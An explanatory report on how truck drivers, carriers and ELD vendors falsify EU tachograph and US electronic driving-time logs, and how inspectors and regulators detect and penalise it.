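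| 30% of foreign trucks in certain British checks in early 2010 had a magnet (Commercial Motor) | A police count of trucks that officers had targeted |

The 30% figure is the least representative, because officers chose trucks they already suspected. The 3% figure covers many more vehicles, but inspectors' preference for suspicious trucks raises it, and their failure to find well-hidden devices lowers it. The Commission assumed that 2% of the whole fleet was in breach of the tachograph rules at any time and converted this to 45,000 vehicles. But 2% of its own fleet figure of six million is 120,000, so the 45,000 figure is best ignored.

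The enforcement associations also told the Commission informally that magnets and similar devices made up around 30% of tachograph offences, and misuse of driver cards around 40%. If both shares applied to the 3%, about one checked vehicle in a hundred had a manipulated sensor, and slightly more had a driver using a card improperly. This rough estimate from an early period suggests that card misuse, the simplest fraud, was at least as common as technical fraud.

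The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) attributes 12% of about 3.03 million offences in 2021 and 2022 to recording equipment, up from 9% of 2.25 million in the previous two years. That is an increase from about 200,000 offences to 360,000. It does not establish that tampering increased, because the category also includes faulty equipment, and authorities may have found more offences by checking 44% more companies at their premises than before.

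### What version 2 makes harder

Hiding a journey with a magnet or a simulator is now much riskier. The sensor should resist or report the magnet, the satellite receiver should show that the truck is moving, and a sudden return to the true speed triggers a separate event record. To avoid a conflict between the sensor and satellite data, a driver would also have to fake the satellite signals, which authentication makes harder. The tachograph records border crossings automatically, so drivers have fewer chances to enter a false country. EU Reporter lists easier software updates among the other improvements, and these updates should help manufacturers correct errors like Stoneridge's.

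Magnet tampering has not stopped, though. In November 2026, Greek police arrested a truck driver at Elefsina for attaching a magnet to the vehicle's "motion valve", presumably the sensor, according to Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026). The arrest does not show that a magnet would work on a version 2 tachograph, and many trucks in domestic haulage still have older models.

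Version 2 does much less to prevent drivers from using borrowed cards, because a better motion record cannot show who is driving. In October 2026, inspectors in The Hague caught a truck driver using another person's card (Transport Online, *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag*, 2026). The driver could not show any record of their own driving and rest times, and the fines could reach at least €14,000. Driving without a card is easier to detect because the vehicle unit still records the driving. Danish police fined one driver 108,000 kroner, about €14,500, for sixteen trips without a card and an illegal tachograph (Transport Online, *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro*, 2026).

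Dishonest workshops also remain a threat. Satellite data can expose a tachograph that shows a moving truck as parked, but a miscalibration of a few per cent produces a much smaller discrepancy, which may look like ordinary measurement error or worn tyres. Finding it still takes a second calibration by someone the carrier has not paid.

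## How are US electronic logs falsified?

Methods of falsifying US electronic logs differ mainly in who has to take part. A driver acting alone can misuse the device's ordinary settings. Inventing a co-driver usually requires the carrier's help, because the carrier creates the accounts. Only the vendor, or someone with the vendor's access to the data, can rewrite a finished log without leaving a trace.

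### What a driver can do alone

The personal-use setting is easy to abuse because it lets a driver move the truck while officially off duty. Dills (2026), in *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*, reports an example from Jeremy Disbrow, a former police officer who is CVSA's specialist on roadside inspections. A driver reaches the 11-hour driving limit or the end of the 14-hour window, switches to personal use and hauls the load for another three hours, which adds 180 miles at 60 miles an hour. An inspector can still see from the odometer readings and approximate positions that a long trip logged as personal use moved the freight closer to the customer.

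Drivers also log work as rest. If a driver records half an hour of fueling as off duty, that time does not count toward the weekly limit, but the 14-hour window keeps running anyway.

Some drivers don't log in. An illustration in CVSA's early 2026 inspection bulletin on false logs shows a driver logged as in the sleeper berth while the truck was moving, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1*. The ELD had recorded that hour as unidentified driving. LeeTrans' *ELD Tampering*, a company's summary of CVSA's guidance, adds two more methods, unplugging the device and using another driver's login. Unplugging it leaves a gap between odometer readings. Using another driver's login, like using a borrowed tachograph card in Europe, produces a genuine record of the truck's movement under the wrong name.

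Most of these tricks leave the original data in place. According to *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs* (Lockridge, 2026), CVSA considers misuse of personal-use status and failure to log in easier to detect than altered data, because in those cases an inspector can usually work out how much the driver really rested.

Some wrong entries are honest mistakes. CVSA acknowledges in Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* that drivers may misunderstand the rules and their exemptions. Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck* reports that false duty records ranked second among driver violations in 2025, but some of the drivers cited were probably confused rather than dishonest.

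### Ghost drivers

A "ghost driver" is a co-driver who exists only in the log. Two people who share a truck can legally keep it moving for most of the day, because one can rest in the sleeper berth while the other drives.

Suppose one person drives for 19 hours in a day, when the limit is 11. If they log the first ten hours under their own name and the other nine under an invented one, neither account exceeds the limit, and each driver appears to have rested while the other drove. The recorded distances, speeds and positions are all accurate, but the log shows two drivers when there was only one.

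In one case from CVSA's bulletin, a carrier got round the ban on duplicate licence numbers by opening another account in the driver's name. According to Lockridge, the carrier changed a capital letter to lowercase and altered one digit of the licence number. The driver then switched between the accounts to keep driving past the legal limits. Transport Topics gives John.Appleseed and j.appleseed as an example of how similar the usernames can be.

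Checking against state records would probably have exposed the invented licence number, but the federal standard doesn't require the device to do this. The check also wouldn't catch a carrier that entered the real licence number of somebody who was at home.

CVSA classes a fictitious account as tampering, although creating one doesn't require changing the device's software. The bulletin requires the inspector to prove that the account is false and document how they verified it. This can be difficult at the roadside, since a lone driver can say that the co-driver got out at the last stop.

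An older version of the fraud uses two devices in one truck, one of them under a fake name. Canadian inspectors also know of the problem, even though devices in Canada are independently certified. The Ontario Trucking Association's *HoS Cheating Evolving in ELD Era* summarises a report on fake co-driver profiles and quotes Marc Taraso, a commercial vehicle inspector with the Halton police in Ontario, on the driver fatigue that results.

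### Having the log rewritten

Some carriers now have their drivers' electronic logs altered, so an inspector who suspects a false log can no longer always start from what the device recorded. Disbrow explains in Overdrive's *ELD tampering* (2025) that these carriers tell drivers to get in touch when they run out of hours. The carrier then contacts a third party, often outside the United States, which quickly alters the log to remove any violations.

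A compliant ELD keeps the original entries and marks the new ones as edits. But on the devices Disbrow describes, whoever edits the log changes the positions, times and other internal data together, and the file usually contains no sign of an edit. Its unkeyed check values don't reveal the change either. Disbrow told Transport Topics that some vendors intentionally design their devices to allow this and often make the changes themselves.

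CVSA's bulletin includes a case from Oregon's transport department. The log showed the driver off duty in Tolleson, Arizona, for a whole day from 9 p.m. on 10 August 2024, but a receipt showed that the driver bought diesel in Strafford, Missouri, on 11 August. The inspector searched the earlier days and found that fuel stop under 8 August, which showed that someone had moved the log back by three days.

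The two towns are 1,304 miles apart, and the bulletin gives the missing driving time as almost 21 hours, which implies an average speed of about 62 miles an hour. One driver could not legally have covered that distance without a ten-hour rest on the way, and it was impossible to tell from the log whether the driver had taken one.

Moving a whole block of entries to earlier dates is an effective way to deceive an inspector, because the distances, speeds and order of the stops remain consistent. Recent driving appears to be several days old and followed by a long rest. An inspector can discover the false dates only by finding a dated record from another source.

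McBeth, a consultant quoted in Overdrive's *Are inspectors missing an easy way to catch HOS cheats*, argues that such edits still leave signs in the log that inspectors could find if they looked. That may well be true of careless editing, but a vendor that controls all the data can also remove the signs, so looking for them would work less well against the most competent offenders.

### Editing as a service

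Some companies advertise openly. Overdrive reported in July 2025 that a service called Logbook Hub was offering on Facebook to "FIX your logbook" for $30 a week. A dispatcher published a video of a call in which he asked the company to help a driver who had used up the day's hours and needed another hour. The person on the line agreed and said a team edited logs around the clock.

A representative of another company, AVN Logistics Group, first told the magazine that the company could add driving time for a driver who had run out of hours. The company later insisted that it made only legal edits. Helping a driver correct honest mistakes is not fraud in itself if the driver approves the changes and the original entries are kept, but no correction can legally extend the driver's hours beyond the limit.

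FMCSA described similar practices by vendors when it removed 133 devices from its list in November 2026. According to Lockridge (2026), in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*, the agency alleged that providers had:

- run support lines that, at a carrier's request, deleted driving time and invented breaks for trucks that were actually moving
- sent inspectors false files in the middle of a roadside check, so that breaches of the driving limits stayed hidden
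- produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, so that the driving time looked shorter

The regulator made these accusations against vendors as a group, and they do not show that every device it removed had been used in all of these ways. Other evidence supports them, however. In Overdrive's *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations*, Lieutenant Chris Brooks of the Tennessee Highway Patrol says that inspectors in the state have seen someone rewrite a log while the truck was stopped at the roadside. This is possible because the inspector receives the file only after asking for it, which gives a remote office a few minutes to replace it. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a driver in a parked truck showing Derek Barrs, the head of FMCSA, how a provider can reset the device.

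### The Extra Mile International case

Drivers gave a more detailed account of such a service in an Illinois court case. About six former drivers for Extra Mile International (EMI), a 207-truck carrier in Orland Park, near Chicago, made sworn declarations in the Circuit Court of Cook County. Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network* (2026) examined these declarations, which are allegations, not court findings.

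The drivers swore that EMI ran a group chat on Telegram, an encrypted messaging app, where they could have hours added to their logs. One said that people calling themselves EMI's "Log Department" sent instructions in the chat about loads, hours and changes to the log. Another swore that an EMI dispatcher told him to download the app so the company could "fix" his hours.

American drivers who have used their weekly limit of 70 hours can start a new count after 34 consecutive hours off. A third driver swore in a declaration that EMI had offered over Telegram to reset the 70 hours without this break. One driver complained about the legality of the practice. All the drivers said that EMI fired them and removed them from the chat in 2024 or 2025.

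The declarations include screenshots of conversations about resetting logs. They implicate Phoenix ELD and Log365, two providers with common ownership. FMCSA removed Phoenix from its registered list, and Log365 had never certified itself as an ELD provider.

On 29 May 2025 the court ordered EMI and Phoenix to preserve all the hours-of-service records and the Telegram discussions about them. EMI's lawyers replied that the company could not comply, because under the user licence Phoenix alone owned and controlled the platform. If that was accurate, only the vendor controlled the records that the law required the carrier to keep.

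In August the lawyers said that nobody associated with EMI knew of any deleted Telegram messages, because the company had outsourced the messaging to a firm in Serbia. A few weeks later, EMI's managing partner testified that he was the sole owner of that firm. He said he had no other involvement in it and made no money from it.

The drivers' lawyer also asked EMI's owner whether Log365 had been able to modify EMI's logs on the Phoenix system. He said he did not know and was not sure whether he could deny it. He could not recall Log365 ever charging EMI for its services. These answers show close ties between him and the firm that handled EMI's messages, but they do not establish that he knew of or ordered any false logs.

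EMI disputes the drivers' account. A member of its safety department told Overdrive that drivers are not always happy when they leave and that these drivers had "no actual proof", but said he had not worked there at the time. Phoenix did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

Several drivers gave similar accounts under oath, and their screenshots make those accounts more credible, but the drivers were dismissed employees in a dispute with the company. The original driving data and the edited logs would be much better evidence, but EMI had not produced them by late March 2026. The court had scheduled a hearing for April on whether EMI was in contempt for failing to produce the records. That hearing would not decide whether the logs were false.

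In May 2026 FMCSA revoked Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which shared an address and ownership with Phoenix, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*. The magazine still called the claims about EMI allegations. The drivers' lawyers had linked Phoenix to nine other ELDs with the same organiser and the same business address in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Some of the nine were still on the federal list in March.

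A shared address is fairly weak evidence by itself, because unrelated companies can use the same registration agent. Common ownership is stronger evidence. Devices with different names may also share software, as Wilkens reported of other brands. FMCSA revoked the devices because it found them noncompliant, which does not prove that anybody used Dragon or Action to alter EMI's logs.

### How a log can imply 130 miles an hour

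The impossible speeds in FMCSA's description follow from simple arithmetic. A truck that travels for 13 hours at 60 miles an hour covers 780 miles, and its driver exceeds the daily limit by two hours. If an editor reduces the driving time to six hours but leaves the start and the destination unchanged, the log implies a speed of

780 miles ÷ 6 hours = 130 miles an hour

Removing two hours would have been enough to make the trip look legal. The editor may have removed seven so that the driver would appear to have five hours of driving left for the day.

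A smaller cut in the logged driving time is much harder to notice. If the log showed 11 hours of driving, the average speed for the same trip would be 71 miles an hour, which is fast for a whole day but possible on an open motorway. Software that flagged every average above 80 miles an hour would catch this trip only if the log showed less than nine and three-quarter hours of driving.

An editor could also delete miles to keep the speed realistic. Six hours at 60 miles an hour is 360 miles, so the log would be 420 miles short. The truck's odometer would still include those miles, and the freight would have been delivered to a place that, according to the log, the truck never reached.

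### Records from outside the truck

A careful edit can make the speeds and distances plausible, so investigators need records that the carrier and the vendor do not control.

| Record | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel receipt | Where and when someone bought fuel for the truck | The carrier may supply a forged copy |
| Toll record | When the truck passed a toll point | Covers only toll roads |
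| Licence-plate camera | When the truck passed the camera | Rarely shows who was driving |
| Freight papers and weighing receipts | Where and when the truck loaded, unloaded or crossed a scale | Show little about the time in between |

A single record can prove that a log is false, as the Missouri receipt did, and two records together can show the longest rest the driver could have taken. Suppose a driver buys fuel at 6 a.m. and passes a toll camera 780 miles away at 8 p.m. the same day. Even at an average of 70 miles an hour, the trip takes just over 11 hours, which leaves less than three hours for stops. A log that shows a ten-hour rest between those times must be false, unless the truck had two drivers.

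A ghost driver makes round-the-clock movement look legal, so receipts and camera footage match the log. Investigators instead need evidence about people, such as payroll records or proof that the co-driver was somewhere else.

Disbrow told Overdrive that in many cases third parties also falsify electronic supporting documents to match the edited log. An inspector who checks the log against a fuel receipt from the driver's phone may therefore be comparing two files falsified by the same party. The fuel station's own copy would be better evidence, but it takes longer to obtain.

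Plate cameras avoid this problem because the authorities can get the data without asking the carrier. Enforcement officers were finding two or three falsified logs a day with plate-camera data, according to a CVSA committee record (2024). The record does not give the number of trucks checked, so the figure does not show how common the fraud was. Committee members also suspected that inspectors were reporting too few cases to FMCSA.

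### Why carriers pay for extra hours

According to Disbrow, drivers often tell inspectors that they work 19 hours a day or more, and dishonest carriers have drivers working at least 90 hours a week. These figures come from the worst cases inspectors find, so they are not typical of American trucking. Ninety hours is 50% more than the seven-day limit of 60 hours that applies to many carriers.

The extra hours are valuable because much of a truck's cost does not depend on how far it goes. Suppose truck payments, insurance and other fixed costs come to $1,500 a week. If an honest driver covers 3,000 miles in that week, the fixed cost is 50 cents a mile. If the driver works 50% longer and covers 4,500 miles, it falls to 33 cents. The carrier could then charge 17 cents a mile less than an honest competitor, earn the same profit on each mile, and have 1,500 more miles to sell.

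Customers see the lower price and faster delivery, but not the real working hours. An honest carrier can match the price only by accepting a lower profit or finding savings elsewhere. Disbrow thinks reputable carriers cannot compete with those that manipulate their logs.

Editing logs appears to cost little compared with what the extra driving can earn. Logbook Hub advertises a price of $30 a week. If each extra mile earned $1 after fuel and wages, half an hour of additional driving at 60 miles an hour would cover that. This is only one advertised price, though, and some vendors may include editing in the normal subscription.

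Drivers paid by the mile earn more when they drive longer, but Disbrow says carriers sometimes force drivers to take part in falsifying logs. Owner-operators who lease their trucks and services to a carrier receive higher rates than employees because they have to cover the cost of the truck. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite research suggesting that these higher rates can strengthen the incentive to break safety rules. But an owner-operator has more reason than an employee to avoid damaging the truck.

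Fines may not remove the profit from falsifying logs. Trucksafe puts the penalty for falsifying electronic records at $3,000 to $10,000, with possible criminal charges. In the example above, the extra miles would bring in $1,500 a week, so the carrier would still gain if it paid a $10,000 fine less often than about once every seven weeks.

Disbrow considers the criminal and civil liability after a collision a much bigger concern than the violation itself. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports a CVSA study of inspections from May 2026 and two years of crash records. Carriers cited for ELD tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers. CVSA presents this as an association. Tired drivers may not account for the whole difference, because carriers that falsify logs may also neglect their brakes or hire less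 carefully.

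## What can an inspector detect at the roadside?

A roadside inspector can usually find excess driving within minutes if the record is accurate, but a false record takes longer to expose. European inspectors look for evidence of falsification mostly in the truck, by checking stored events, seals and the sensor. American inspectors often need a document from outside the recorder, such as a fuel receipt.

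### A check in Europe

The inspector asks for the driver card and any handwritten records, compares the photograph on the card with the driver, and inserts a control card into the tachograph. The control card opens the vehicle unit's memory, which the inspector can read on the display, print or download as a signed file. Software can then add up the hours in the file and mark every period that breaks a limit.

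Drivers must account for the current day and the previous 56 days. The period was 28 days until 31 December 2024, when a change from the EU's 2020 reform took effect. First-generation driver cards only have to hold 28 days of records. The vehicle unit stores about a year, but only for its own truck, so an inspector may not be able to reconstruct the older weeks of a driver who often changes vehicles.

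An inspector who has just watched a truck arrive can test whether the tachograph shows that it was moving a few minutes ago. The driver caught in Rochdale with a magnet failed this test. A driver who removes the magnet in time may still leave a motion conflict in the vehicle unit, and a driver who swaps a borrowed card for their own before stopping leaves a record of the swap.

The inspector also examines the seals and compares them with the plaque that the workshop attached at the last calibration. A broken seal, or one with the wrong mark, is a good reason to look further. An intact seal is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since a dishonest fitter can put a genuine seal on a badly calibrated tachograph.

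Inspectors cannot easily measure a calibration or take a sensor apart at the roadside. If they reasonably suspect fraud, the 2014 tachograph regulation allows them to send the truck to an approved workshop, which tests the tachograph and searches for manipulation devices. The authorities may keep any device the workshop finds as evidence, along with the vehicle unit and the driver card. It is better for inspectors to use a different workshop from the one that did the last calibration.

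### Reading the tachograph of a passing truck

Inspectors can read some data from a smart tachograph without stopping the truck. A reader beside or above the road sends a request by short-range radio, and the tachograph replies through an antenna, usually near the windscreen. The tachograph encrypts its reply, and the inspector needs the key on a control card to decrypt it.

The 2014 regulation limits the reply to data that may point to manipulation or misuse. Most of it can also have an innocent cause.

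| Data sent | What it may point to | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Latest attempt to breach security | A foreign or altered sensor | Failing hardware |
| Longest power cut | A driver switching off the tachograph | A repair or flat battery |
| Sensor fault or motion data error | Interference with the sensor or cable | A loose connection |
| Motion conflict | A magnet or a simulated gearbox | A ferry crossing |
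| Driving without a valid card | Hidden driving time | An expired card |
| Card inserted while driving | A late change of card to hide hours | A forgetful driver |
| Changes to the clock | Shifted driving or rest | A routine correction |
| Calibration data, including the last two dates | A false calibration | New tyres |
| Registration number and recorded speed | A recorded speed below the true one | Measurement error |
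| Excess driving time (version 2 only) | A breach of the driving limits | A delay that the rules excuse |

The recorded speed is especially useful because the inspector can measure the truck's speed independently. If a truck passes at 80 kilometres an hour while its tachograph records zero, the tachograph's measurement is wrong.

A suspicious remote reading can have an innocent cause, so the regulation does not allow it to trigger an automatic fine. The inspector has to stop the truck and find out what happened. The authorities must delete the data within three hours unless it indicates possible manipulation or misuse. They must also delete it if the roadside check does not confirm the suspicion.

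Even an imperfect reading can greatly improve how inspectors choose which trucks to stop. Suppose that 1,000 trucks pass during a shift, 30 of them have manipulated tachographs, and the inspectors have time for 20 checks. Random checks would find, on average, fewer than one of the 30. If the readings flagged 60 trucks, 20 of them manipulated, then 20 checks among the flagged trucks would find six or seven on average.

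The reading is much less useful for detecting a borrowed card, because it does not include the driver's name and a genuine card causes no fault or event. Trucks with older tachographs send no reading.

Member states had until August 2024 to equip their inspectors with remote readers "to an appropriate extent". That wording sets no minimum number, so a country with only a few readers could argue that it complies. The European Commission's enforcement report covers 2021 and 2022, before the deadline, so it cannot show how many countries met it.

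### How much European countries check

Each member state must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. At least 30% of the checked days must be checked at the roadside and at least 50% at carriers' premises. The version of the Enforcement Directive on EUR-Lex also requires the checks to cover "a large and representative cross-section" of drivers, companies and vehicles, so inspectors should not check only trucks that seem suspicious.

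In 2021 and 2022, member states checked 111.7 million working days, or 4.7% of the total. National shares ranged from 0.5% in Malta to 21.3% in Romania, and six countries fell below the minimum. The Commission estimates each country's total from its registered vehicles, so a country that inspects many foreign trucks can report a high share even if it rarely checks its own.

Inspectors stopped 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside over the two years, 13% fewer than in 2019 and 2020, while the share of days checked at carriers' premises rose from 40% to 47%. An inspector in an office can compare months of tachograph data with invoices and payroll records, but will not find a magnet on a truck that is out on the road.

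The number of officers trained to read the data also fell. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), a staff document published with the report, counts 60,040 officers involved in checks. Of these, 17,081 were trained to analyse digital tachographs, down from 20,058 two years earlier. They shared 8,336 units of analysis equipment, down from 13,067. France had 1,209 units for 1,310 trained officers, while Belgium had 132 for 3,598.

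Member states reported 3.03 million offences for these years, or 2.7 for every 100 working days checked. Of these, 12%, or about 0.3 per 100 days, involved recording equipment, including cases of faulty equipment.

### A check in the United States

American inspectors choose trucks partly by the carrier's history. Many weigh stations use electronic bypass systems that signal a truck to pass or pull in, depending on the carrier's safety score. Dills's *How inspectors are catching remote ELD cheats* describes a station in Tennessee that required every truck to pull in during Roadcheck, CVSA's annual three-day inspection campaign. A trooper there said that officers don't choose trucks by any single factor, and that they get to know the ones that pass every day.

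In a driver-only inspection, the officer looks at the log on the ELD's screen and asks the driver to send the file. The file goes through FMCSA's server to software that calculates the hours and flags possible violations. According to Overdrive's *'Man v. machine' comes to the roadside*, most inspectors are now thoroughly familiar with this software, which contributed to a growing emphasis on checking hours.

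The software easily detects violations in an accurate log. If the log shows 12 hours of driving, an hour over the limit, the software flags it immediately. But anyone fabricating a log makes sure the hours add up, so the software finds little to flag in a competent forgery.

The officer then has to compare the log with supporting documents and what the driver says. In Arizona, troopers also look for signs of fatigue, such as bloodshot eyes. If a driver seems tired but the log shows a full night's rest, the officer has reason to check further, though tiredness alone does not prove the log is false.

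Overdrive's *Roadcheck* gives an example of evidence that could justify a citation. A driver arrives in Lebanon, New Hampshire, with a log showing they have just left the sleeper berth, but a fuel receipt in the cab shows they were in New Haven, Connecticut, four hours earlier. An inspector told the magazine that officers need only "reasonable suspicion" for a citation, because fabricating a log is not a criminal offence. However, CVSA's Jeremy Disbrow told Transport Topics that tampering is a crime in some jurisdictions.

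### When the log changes during the check

Dills describes a stop by a Tennessee trooper, Freddy Hart, of a small truck without a sleeper. The driver's log showed several ten-hour periods in the sleeper berth, and the previous day was blank. By the time the file reached the inspection system, the log looked entirely different. The driver said he did not know how this had happened and suggested that someone in the carrier's office had changed it. Hart could not prove a violation because he had not documented the first version.

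Inspectors can guard against changes to a log during an inspection by copying it first. In Wisconsin, when a driver fails to stop at a weigh station, officers transfer the log as soon as they catch up with the truck, before escorting it back. Captain Karl Mittelstadt of the state's highway patrol said inspectors have sometimes completed the inspection and found that the logs were "all different", but they still had the original. Tennessee troopers photograph the screen and use body cameras.

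A copy of the log made early in the stop is good evidence of a change made later in the stop. It doesn't help if someone rewrote the log an hour before the stop, because the copy is already false. Sergeant Anthony Cattabriga of the New Hampshire State Police told Overdrive that "we're behind the curve on this" and that it takes detective work to decide whether a log is real.

### The out-of-service rule for tampering

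Until April 2026, an inspector who found a fabricated log might have no grounds to stop the driver from continuing. According to Overdrive, the old criterion for false entries required the inspector to prove that the driver would have exceeded the driving or duty limits. If the forgery hid when the driver had rested, the inspector lacked the evidence to prove this.

CVSA's new criterion, in effect since 1 April 2026, no longer requires this proof if tampering with the log prevents the inspector from reconstructing the hours. CVSA's inspection bulletin explains how tampering differs from an ordinary false log, and Lockridge summarises the possible outcomes.

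| What the inspector finds | Federal rule cited | What happens to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| A false log, but the real hours are clear and within the limits | 395.8(e)(1) | May continue |
| A false log, and the real hours are over a limit | 395.8(e)(1) | Must stop until legally able to drive again |
| Tampering that makes the real hours impossible to determine | 395.8(e)(2) | Must stop for 10 consecutive hours |

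A driver who uses the personal-use setting to haul a load for three more hours would usually fall into the second group, because the log still shows when the truck moved. The driver in the Oregon case, whose log someone had shifted by three days, belongs in the third. Explaining the automatic ten hours, Disbrow told Dills that "the entire thing is a work of fiction".

Ten hours is the normal daily rest, but it may be too short for the worst cases. *CVSA's OOSC, Part I, Item 9. Driver's Record of Duty Status (2025)* records a Colorado state trooper's proposal to hold drivers for 34 hours in such cases. In July 2025 the trooper inspected a truck whose log contained an invented 34-hour rest, and disproved the entry with shipping papers and a call to the shipper. The trooper could show that the driver had broken the 11-hour and 14-hour daily limits, which reset after 10 hours off, but could not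 calculate the total for the weekly 70-hour limit, which takes 34 hours off to reset.

The committee closed the proposal without a vote. Members objected that a 34-hour out-of-service order would look like a punishment, when such orders are meant to remove an immediate danger. They also worried about the harm to a driver and carrier if an inspector made a mistake. Both objections are reasonable, but a driver who has secretly worked 90 hours in a week can still legally drive after one night's rest if nobody can reconstruct the log.

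Some members also doubted that a driver with a fabricated log would obey a 34-hour order. The same doubt applies to the ten-hour order. According to Lieutenant Thomas Conlon, New Hampshire's police document the order but do not stay to watch the driver.

Canada's federal regulations, published by Justice Canada, similarly allow an inspector to stop a driver who uses a re-engineered or reprogrammed ELD if the tampering makes it impossible to determine whether the driver complied with the limits.

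### How often inspectors find false logs

US inspectors cited 58,382 false logs in 2025, according to Transport Topics. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts that year's roadside inspections at more than 3.1 million. That is just under two false-log violations per 100 inspections, but the share of drivers with false logs was probably smaller, since one inspection can produce several violations.

Roadcheck's driver focus in May 2026 was tampering. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 54,575 inspections across North America, 53,271 of which included the driver.

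| Roadcheck, 12–14 May 2026 | Number | Per 1,000 driver inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers placed out of service for any reason | 3,184 | 60 |
| Out-of-service violations of the hours-of-service limits | 929 | 17 |
| Out-of-service violations for false logs | 266 | 5 |
| Out-of-service violations for ELD tampering | 146 | 3 |

FleetOwner calls the 146 tampering cases "orders", but they may include several violations by the same driver. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* gives their share as 3.7%. This matches their share of the 3,969 driver violations calculated from the national figures in Truckers News' *Roadcheck results* (2026), rather than of the 3,184 drivers.

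The number of violations could be much higher than the number of drivers involved. In Overdrive's *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*, the state's police say they record a separate violation for each falsified day, which gives about 2.4 per inspection. At the same ratio, Roadcheck's 146 violations would involve about 60 drivers. Inspectors elsewhere were less sure how to count, and in April 2026 one asked CVSA to add the day-by-day method to its written policy, according to CVSA's *Operational Policy 14* (2026).

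The focus on tampering did not change the results dramatically. In 2025, false logs made up 10.0% of driver out-of-service violations, according to FreightWaves' *CVSA's 2025 International Roadcheck Puts Fleets Under the Microscope* (2025), or about 330 violations based on the total in CVSA's *2025 roadcheck results* (2025). In 2026, false logs and tampering together accounted for 412 violations, or 10.4%. The number rose by about a quarter, but some of the increase may come from counting each falsified day separately.

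Roadcheck probably understates the problem, because CVSA announces the dates and the focus months in advance. A carrier that relies on false logs can keep its trucks parked for three days or tell its drivers to be careful.

The difference between states is better evidence that inspectors miss many cases. Oregon's transport department says it stopped 283 drivers for tampering between 1 April and 17 May 2026, according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*. Overdrive found that about half of all states recorded fewer than ten such violations, or none, over the first two months. Trucks cross state lines constantly, so fraud is unlikely to be that concentrated in Oregon. Oregon had trained its inspectors on the problem for more than two years, but it would not disclose their methods.

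### The chance of a check and the cost of getting caught

The European figures imply about 2.4 billion working days over 2021 and 2022. Inspectors checked 3.75 million drivers at the roadside in that time, so a driver's chance of being stopped on a given working day was about one in 630. A driver who worked 240 days a year could expect to be stopped about once every two and a half years.

An inspector can also detect a trip at a later stop, because inspectors read the records of earlier days too. Roadside checks covered about 2.5% of all working days in 2021 and 2022, when drivers had to carry 28 days of records. Checks at carriers' premises covered another 2.2%. With 56 days of records, the same number of roadside stops could cover about 5% of working days, if inspectors read the whole record.

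The American estimate is rougher because it relies on an assumed number of drivers. If four million drivers each worked 240 days a year, 3.1 million inspections would give each driver about a one in 310 chance of being inspected on a working day, or one inspection every 16 months. But an American inspector normally sees only the current day and the previous seven, which include about six working days. The chance that an inspector ever looks at a given day's log is therefore about 2%. American drivers may be stopped more often than European ones, but inspectors see far fewer days of records at each stop.

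These are averages. A truck that passes a busy weigh station every day is more likely to be inspected than one on back roads, and carriers with poor safety scores should attract more inspections. An inspector may also fail to recognise a false log.

Penalties in the EU vary because each country sets its own. In the Dutch and Danish cases of card misuse, they reached about €14,000 for one driver. The 2006 driving-time regulation also requires member states to let their authorities immobilise a truck if an offence clearly endangers road safety. The carrier may lose more than the driver, since EU law counts using a manipulation device among the most serious infringements, for which a company can lose its operating licence.

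In the United States, the ten-hour order delays the carrier's load. The fine is nominally the larger penalty, but inspections are too rare for it to remove the profit from cheating. In the earlier example, the carrier profited from cheating unless it paid a $10,000 fine about once every seven weeks. On the estimate above, a driver faces an inspection only about once every 62 working weeks. Inspectors would have to stop the truck about nine times as often, and recognise every false log, to make the fraud unprofitable through fines alone.

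Stopping one driver also leaves the same ELD model in use in other trucks. Members of CVSA's committee asked whether an inspector could have a badly manipulated device shut down immediately and were told no. The inspector has to report it to FMCSA.

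## What happens when the US regulator revokes a device?

When FMCSA receives a report about a suspect ELD, it can start a procedure to remove the product from its registered list. Carriers may use only devices on that list, so a revocation forces every customer to replace the product, including those that never falsified a log.

### Notice, answer and review

FMCSA must first give the vendor a chance to object or to correct the fault. Section 5.4 of the technical standard, in the current text on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the steps:

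1. FMCSA sends the vendor a written notice with its reasons and any corrections the vendor must make to keep the device on the list.
2. The vendor has 30 days to explain why FMCSA has the facts wrong, or how it will correct the faults. If it does not answer, FMCSA removes the device.
3. If the vendor answers in time, FMCSA withdraws, changes or confirms the notice.
4. The vendor then has 60 days to do what the decision requires. If it fails, FMCSA removes the device.
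5. Within 30 days of the removal, the vendor may request an administrative review and must explain what error it thinks FMCSA made. The outcome is the agency's final decision, after which a company can normally go to court.

A vendor that ignores the notice can lose its listing after a month, but one that answers on the last day can keep it for 90 days, even if FMCSA immediately rules against the vendor. The listing may last longer, because the standard sets no deadline for FMCSA's decision. In its FAQ, FMCSA says the procedure gives carriers assurance and protects the vendor's interest in its product. But the agency has to notify only the vendor, so a carrier could buy a device during those months without knowing that FMCSA was about to remove it from the list.

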